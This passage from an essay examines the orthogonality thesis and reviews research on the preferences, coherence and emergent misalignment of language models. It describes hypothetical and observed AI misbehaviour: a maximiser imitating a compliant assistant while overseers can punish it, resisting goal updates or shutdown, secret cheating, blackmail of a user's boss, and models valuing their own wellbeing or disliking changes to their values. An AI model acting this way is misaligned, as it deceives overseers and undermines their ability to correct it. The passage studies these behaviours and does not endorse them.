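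Some loss of ability might not matter much. In the comments on Arbital, Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as efficient a thinker as any other agent with the same resources, and about as advanced in its technology. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, on which any disadvantage would shrink towards zero as the agents became more sophisticated. He thought 99% confidence in the thesis was much too high even on a looser standard than Yudkowsky's. But his doubts did not support moral realism, because he thought that if a powerful agent could not have certain goals, those goals were much more likely to include human values than paperclips.

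## From possible agents to the ones that get built

Some critics accept that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, and do not expect intelligence to make a machine kind, but still doubt that anybody will build one or anything much like it. They complain that arguments about which minds could exist are little help in predicting which minds people will make, and that those who warn about AI often treat a possible mind as a likely one. Most defenders of the thesis would grant that the two are different. The two sides disagree about what else is needed to show that a possible agent is likely, and whether anyone has supplied it.

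### Possible, likely and unrelated

Bostrom and Armstrong argued mainly for the weak claim that an agent could combine high intelligence with almost any final goal. A stronger claim is that there is a substantial chance that very capable systems will have goals harmful to people. The strongest is that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated, so knowing how intelligent a machine is gives you no information about its goals. Readers who take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated" can easily mistake the thesis for this last claim.

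Even if goals and intelligence were unrelated, the machines people build would not necessarily be fatal to humans. Only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a machine with a randomly drawn goal would almost certainly be fatal, but it is doubtful that a real machine's goal would resemble a random draw. Similarly, nearly every way of joining a thousand tonnes of steel would fail to carry a train across a river, yet most railway bridges carry trains because engineers do not choose the arrangement at random.

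A defender can answer that builders who aim at a good goal may still miss, and that a small error in a goal may do more harm than a small error in a bridge. Suppose human values had 100 separate parts and training had a 99% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The chance of getting all 100 right would be about 37%. With 1,000 parts, it would be about 4 in 100,000. But these figures are frightening only if a single error is disastrous, which depends on the error. Thorstad's machine that cares slightly too much about green tea has one part wrong, but that error wouldn't kill anyone.

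Intelligence and final goals may also be correlated for reasons unrelated to moral truth. Almost no developers want a machine that kills its owners. If copying a human brain turned out to be the easiest way to build an AI, the copy would have roughly human motives. Perhaps a machine cannot model social life well without some social feeling of its own. Bostrom's remark that a simple goal would be easier to build than humanlike values also implies a correlation, though not a reassuring one. Nobody knows how strong any of these effects would be.

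Arbital's entry on the thesis also makes no claim about whether a researcher would want to build an AI that makes paperclips or a nice one. It separately lists further claims about methods that people could really use. "Implementation dependence" is the claim that the methods within human reach are varied enough to produce both AI that shares our values and AI that does not. "Value loadability" is the claim that at least one such method lets the builders choose the goal. The contrary view, "pragmatic inevitability", is that almost every method within reach leads to an agent that behaves as if it had one particular goal, whatever the builders wanted. AIXI cannot settle any of these questions, because nobody could ever run it.

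Defenders of the thesis therefore usually reply that it removes only one reason for comfort, the hope that a machine with a bad goal would correct itself as it became more intelligent. This is a reason to examine how training shapes a machine's goals, but it does not show that disaster will follow. To expect disaster, one would also have to believe that training will produce goals the developers did not intend, in systems that pursue them consistently and ably enough to do great harm before anyone stops them.

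### Competition between agents

Some critics accept that a paperclip maximiser is possible but expect competition to eliminate it. As the phlogiston example suggested, a maximiser may have to work out again what counts as a paperclip whenever its understanding of physics changes. A rival that wanted only to become more intelligent would not have to do this. They argue that even a small advantage might decide a long, ruthless contest, so the winners would be agents that value intelligence for its own sake. Such an agent might have no more use for people than a maximiser has.

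These critics point to human history. Evolution gave our ancestors a desire for status and an urge to explore the next valley, and those drives now lead their descendants to build telescopes and solve chess problems. If intelligence carried those drives so far from their original objects, it seems odd to expect a much greater intelligence to leave the goal of making paperclips unchanged.

The standard answer is that a maximiser would do science anyway, because science leads to more paperclips. The critics respond that this shows only how such an agent could keep up at any given moment, not that its motives would survive repeated revolutions in its picture of the world. But the burden looks small. The agent has to redefine "paperclip" only once for each revolution, so the work would hardly grow as it took over more matter. Its rival has the same problem, since "more intelligent" is not a term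 of physics either. The rival would have to decide, for example, whether a faster but narrower mind counted as an improvement.

The human example is also weaker evidence than it seems. People never evolved an explicit goal of leaving descendants, so they had no such goal to protect when they became intelligent. And competition does not always favour intelligence, as the success of ants and bacteria shows.

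An agent that gained overwhelming power early could suppress its rivals and keep its goal, even an inefficient one. The critics say it would still need a great deal of intelligence to watch for new threats and control its own successors. That is true, but an agent can need intelligence without wanting it for its own sake, and the maximiser could go on treating it as a means to paperclips. At most, the argument concerns which goals would become common after a long contest among roughly equal agents, so it is a poor guide to what the first powerful system would want.

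### What training rewards

A more practical argument starts from how people build AI systems now. Developers don't write a final goal into a neural network. They adjust a huge number of parameters in small steps, most of which slightly improve the network's score on some task, and stop when it performs well enough. This doesn't guarantee that the resulting system wants a high score, or that it pursues anything to the limit. A network that has learned to recognise paperclips by their shine may still look for shine when given plastic ones.

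On this view, developers would also discard a single-minded maximiser long before it became dangerous. A maximiser might run one paperclip factory, while another uses an ordinary assistant that does whatever jobs it is given. If the owners ask for cheaper wire, the assistant suggests a supplier within the hour, while the maximiser wants to spend a year comparing alloys. If the owners decide to make staples instead, the assistant accepts an update. The maximiser would lose everything it wants, so it may try to stop them even if it has only a slim chance of succeeding. If it failed, the owners would scrap it and buy another copy of the assistant.

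The same reasoning applies to violence. A system might gain from a little secret cheating, but if it openly injured people, its owners would shut it down, and the more people it injured, the more certain this would be. Violence would benefit the system only if it completely defeated humanity, and a process that improves a system in small steps has no obvious way to get there when every step along the way leaves the system worse off. A system that had often been penalised for small harms would probably have learned something like "do not hurt people", which is a simpler rule than "do not hurt people unless you can defeat all of them at once".

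The last step is the least secure. "Do whatever your overseers approve of while they can punish you" is also a simple rule, and it leads to the same good behaviour as long as people remain in control. Training responds to behaviour, so it may not separate the two rules. A maximiser that understood its position would copy the assistant in nearly everything, including the prompt answer about wire. The critics have a good point about the switch to staples, which the maximiser would find harder to accept because the update might erase its goal.

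The argument also assumes that abilities grow slowly enough for developers to see small failures before large ones, and that developers punish the failures they see. But an army might reward a system for killing, and a company might ignore failures while its profits rose. With those qualifications, the argument implies that ordinary training is unlikely to produce a literal paperclip maximiser. It is less reassuring about AI in general, because a system can be dangerous without being single-minded.

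The way a system stores its skills can also tie them to its goal. A planner with a separate, replaceable goal has to work out its actions afresh each time, whereas a network can learn directly what to do in each situation. The network then acts quickly and uses no resources on facts irrelevant to its task, but much of its skill may be useless for any other goal. Designers who want cheap, fast systems will often accept that limitation. In practice, keeping a goal separate from the ability to pursue it may make a system slower and more expensive.

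### The cost of holding a goal

Christiano's doubts about strong orthogonality, in the comments on Arbital, are about difficulties of this kind. He thought the only robust argument for the thesis concerned agents with unlimited computing power, and was not entirely sure even of that. For agents with limited resources, he described several ways some goals might take more resources to hold than others.

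One of them comes from inside the agent. A powerful mind may contain many processes, and some may come to promote their own spread instead of the agent's goal. Controlling them takes constant effort. An agent that merely wanted to reproduce and extend its influence could put less effort into this and let competition change its character.

Another possibility is that the most useful learning methods optimise sensory signals, as AIXI does. Redirecting such a method towards something in the outside world might use up a constant fraction of the agent's resources, however large the agent became. Arbital's entry reports Christiano's related worry that developers may be able to supervise training properly only for goals defined directly by sense data. Goals such as keeping people happy or making real paperclips would then be at a disadvantage.

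He also considered how much space a goal takes up. Suppose a mind devotes only a billionth of its storage to its goal. The goal can then guide behaviour only above a certain scale, and everything below that scale must work the same way for any goal. If such all-purpose machinery turns out to be impossible, an agent with a complex goal, such as promoting human values, will have to do at least slightly more work than one with a simple goal, such as making paperclips. A designer could try to shorten a complex goal by pointing to it, as in "follow the instructions in that envelope", but even the pointer might be longer than the simplest goals.

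Yudkowsky asked whether a small loss of efficiency would matter much in practice, and Christiano replied with a toy model. Two projects are racing, and whichever does better takes over the world. Luck makes each project's productivity vary by a typical factor of two in either direction. More exactly, the logarithm of productivity follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ln 2. If one project works at a fraction *e* of the other's efficiency, its chance of winning is

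Φ( ln *e* / (√2 × ln 2) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. With a 5% handicap, *e* is 0.95 and the chance is about 48%, the figure Christiano gave. The same formula gives the other rows:

| Efficiency compared with the rival | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 95% | 48% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 10% | 1% |

In a single race, luck far outweighs a small handicap. If the contest lasted longer, good and bad luck would tend to average out and the handicap would matter more. If there were 100 stages, each with its own independent luck, and the best average result won, the project with the 5% handicap would win about 30% of the time. More competitors would also lower its chance of winning.

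Christiano was thinking of a project with good values that had to compete against less scrupulous ones, and he called the loss "regrettable but far from catastrophic". He hoped that even slight coordination between projects would avoid it. He worried more that people might carelessly estimate that a safe method was 10% as effective as its rival when it was 0.0001% as effective. In his model, a method that weak would have practically no chance.

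The arithmetic is the same if the handicapped competitor is a paperclip maximiser. If its goal made it 5% less efficient, strong orthogonality would be false in Christiano's strict sense, but the maximiser would still win nearly half its races against a single rival. A critic who wants to show that such agents are unlikely would need to show that the goal reduces efficiency by much more than that, or that nobody will build one.

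### Values learned from text

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that intelligence and values evolved together. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, its sense of taste is both predicting that the berry may be poisonous and rejecting it. The paper also argues that people have many partly conflicting utility functions rather than a single one, each active in different circumstances. For example, hunger favours a second helping, while the wish to lose weight opposes it.

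Heylighen thinks a language model has no drives of its own and takes its goals from its users, because it does not have to keep itself alive. It absorbs human values because it learns to continue text that people have written, and most published writing condemns murder and theft. If asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly answer with something like "morally wrong". Heylighen imagines asking a very advanced model to design a system that maximises paperclip production. He puts the probability at zero that it would propose using people, even if it had the information needed to turn living tissue into paperclips. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to such models, since they learn what is true and what is acceptable from the same text.

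Heylighen goes further and argues that a strict maximiser could not cope with the real world at all. With about 30 possible moves per turn and about 60 turns per game, chess has about 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games. No computer could examine them all, and real life offers far more possibilities than chess. Intelligent beings manage by ignoring nearly everything, and Heylighen believes that they use their many values to decide what to ignore. A maximiser that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider rust, termites, hurricanes and nesting birds, and then how its precautions interfered with one another, since replacing wood with metal to stop termites, for example, would lead to more rust.

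The chess example can also be used against Heylighen. AlphaZero has one aim, to win, and it plays superbly without examining 4 × 10⁸⁸ games because it has learned which positions are promising. This learned judgement does what Heylighen wants values to do, while serving a single goal. A maximiser would need similar judgement about what matters for paperclips, and, like a factory manager, it would not have to remove every obstacle. Heylighen could answer that chess, unlike the world, has fixed rules. It is uncertain whether a machine that cared only about paperclips could learn such judgement for the whole world, but the size of the search does not rule it out.

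Heylighen's estimate of zero is also too confident. A model that can continue crime novels as well as sermons has learned how murderers plan. Further training affects which kind of text it produces, as OpenAI's researchers found when a sign error made their cheerful model write obscene text. Heylighen accepts that a model might try to save a user's job by blackmailing the user's boss, and he wants guardrails to prevent this. His account also fits systems that mainly continue text better than it fits systems that developers have trained further, by reinforcement learning, to get results in long tasks.

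Still, he makes a good case against treating an AI's goal as a random draw. A model that first learns from human writing does not start with an arbitrary goal, and this should lower anyone's estimate of how likely a literal paperclip maximiser is. Experiments are needed to test whether the values it picks up would hold under further training, and his paper reports none.

### What trained models prefer

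In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether 23 language models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary, have anything like a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time and made it answer only "A" or "B" to say which event it would prefer. Because the order of the options can affect the answer, they asked in both orders and combined the results.

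They then looked for circular preferences, like the one among tea, coffee and water. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all groups of three, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The largest models had them in fewer than 1% of groups. A fitted utility function also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. This function gives each event an average utility and some random variation around it. For example, if two events' averages differ by 1 and both vary with a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose the one with the higher average about 76% of the time.

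Most of this evidence concerns what models say they prefer, which may differ from what they would do. Mazeika and colleagues partly addressed this by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a certain museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which is well short of always, and the test still measured what they said rather than what they did.

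An agent can have consistent preferences without being a maximiser in the paperclip sense. Someone who cares about family, music and justice can rank 500 events without ever preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The result weakens one reason for doubting that trained systems could ever have stable goals, so it has some bearing on how likely a maximiser is. It has little bearing on whether one is possible, because nobody had shown that agents with consistent preferences could not exist.

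The more capable the models were, as measured by a standard test of general knowledge, the more alike their preferences became, even across different families of models. This bears directly on the claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated, because a model's capability gave some information about its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the preferences converge because developers train large models on much the same text, which fits Heylighen's account. If so, the similarity comes from shared training and not from intelligence as such, so it doesn't support Armstrong's convergence thesis.

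The shared values were not all good. The researchers compared how much a model valued different numbers of lives in different countries, and calculated that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. GPT-4o also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. However, larger models generally disfavoured outcomes that gave an AI power by force. Human writing seems to have given these models values that are much less alien than a desire to maximise paperclips, though not as uniformly decent as Heylighen expects.

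Two further experiments concern instrumental goals and reflective stability. In the first, the researchers used 20 small scenarios in which, for example, one starting position led to a good outcome 70% of the time and another only 20% of the time. Larger models' preferences between starting positions more closely matched the value of the likely outcomes, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. In the second, they described futures in which the model's preference between two events had reversed. Larger models tended to dislike such a future more when they had held the original preference strongly. This resembles Gandhi's attitude to the pill, but the researchers say it does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

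They also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in new situations. The experiment has a small bearing on which goals are possible because it shows people deliberately changing a trained model's preferences, but political opinions are very different from a final goal.

### Consistent and inconsistent failures

A paperclip maximiser fails its makers in the same direction every time. Present models may fail quite differently, according to Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same task many times, at least 30 in most of their experiments, and split the error into two parts:

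error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

For example, suppose ten automatic tests check a piece of code. One model always passes the same five tests and fails the other five. Another passes each test half the time, at random. Both fail five tests on average, but the first model's error is all bias, so its incoherence is 0. The second model's average result on each test is ½, so its squared bias and variance are both ¼, and its incoherence is ½.

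Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that was random. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much less consistent, though about equally accurate.

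Among the Qwen3 models, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors stayed as inconsistent or became more so, though this last trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to act like an optimiser by imitating, step by step, a procedure for finding the lowest point of a curve. Even in these networks, variance came to dominate the errors as size increased. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

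This evidence makes it less likely that these models are maximisers. But high bias doesn't show that a model has a wrong goal, since a model that always misremembers the same chemical fact has high bias without having any goal. Inconsistent behaviour can also serve a single goal, as when a maximiser chooses a different town for its factory on each attempt but makes the same number of clips. The researchers mostly avoided mistaking this kind of variation for incoherence by scoring results against known right answers. Open-ended safety questions had no right answer, so for those they could measure only how much the wording varied. Sonnet 4 gave a different reply nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected, but those replies could have expressed different views or the same view in different words.

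The measure is the random share of a model's errors, so it can also rise while the model makes fewer errors of both kinds. A rare but consistent error might still be the dangerous one. These models all date from 2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts made errors more consistent, so a developer who wanted a steadier agent could start with that method.

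That last result helps reconcile Hägele and colleagues' findings with those of Mazeika and colleagues, who found that models became more coherent as they grew. Mazeika and colleagues asked for one-letter answers and combined many of them, which removes much of the randomness, whereas Hägele and colleagues measured the randomness and found most of it in long, hard tasks. A model may have fairly stable preferences on average and still be bad at acting on them for hours at a time, let alone for the years that taking over the world to make paperclips would require.

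### Misalignment that spreads

If models take their values from human writing, it matters how easily further training can change those values. In what researchers call "emergent misalignment", training a model on a narrow task changes its behaviour much more widely. Suppose a developer trains a model to give bad advice on one subject, and it then gives hostile answers on many others. The developer did not choose the wider change and might not think to test for it.

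Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, investigated why the effect is broad but uneven. They varied the schedule of the narrow training to look for runs in which the model learned the task equally well but stayed better behaved elsewhere, and found no strong example. This suggests that the wider change is not just a result of one particular training schedule, although a different method might still avoid it.

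They also recorded the model's internal activity as it read each test question before the narrow training, and used this to predict, to some extent, how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. So the damage depended partly on what the model was like to begin with. Finally, they found a moderate to high overlap between how the narrow training changed the model's internal activity on the training questions and how it changed it on the test questions.

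These results bear on likelihood, and they give some support to both sides. They make it easier to believe that ordinary training could give a system values nobody intended, which is one of the premises behind warnings about AI. They also show that Heylighen's default is not guaranteed. But a model that misbehaves on some questions and not on others does not look like an agent with a single new goal, and none of the results resembles an obsession with paperclips.

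An alignment score cannot show whether goals and intelligence can vary independently, because a model that had only become less capable might also give worse answers. Researchers would have to test the same model's ability to plan, program and predict before and after the narrow training. If it did equally well both times but used those abilities for ends it had previously refused to serve, it would be a small working example of what the orthogonality thesis allows.
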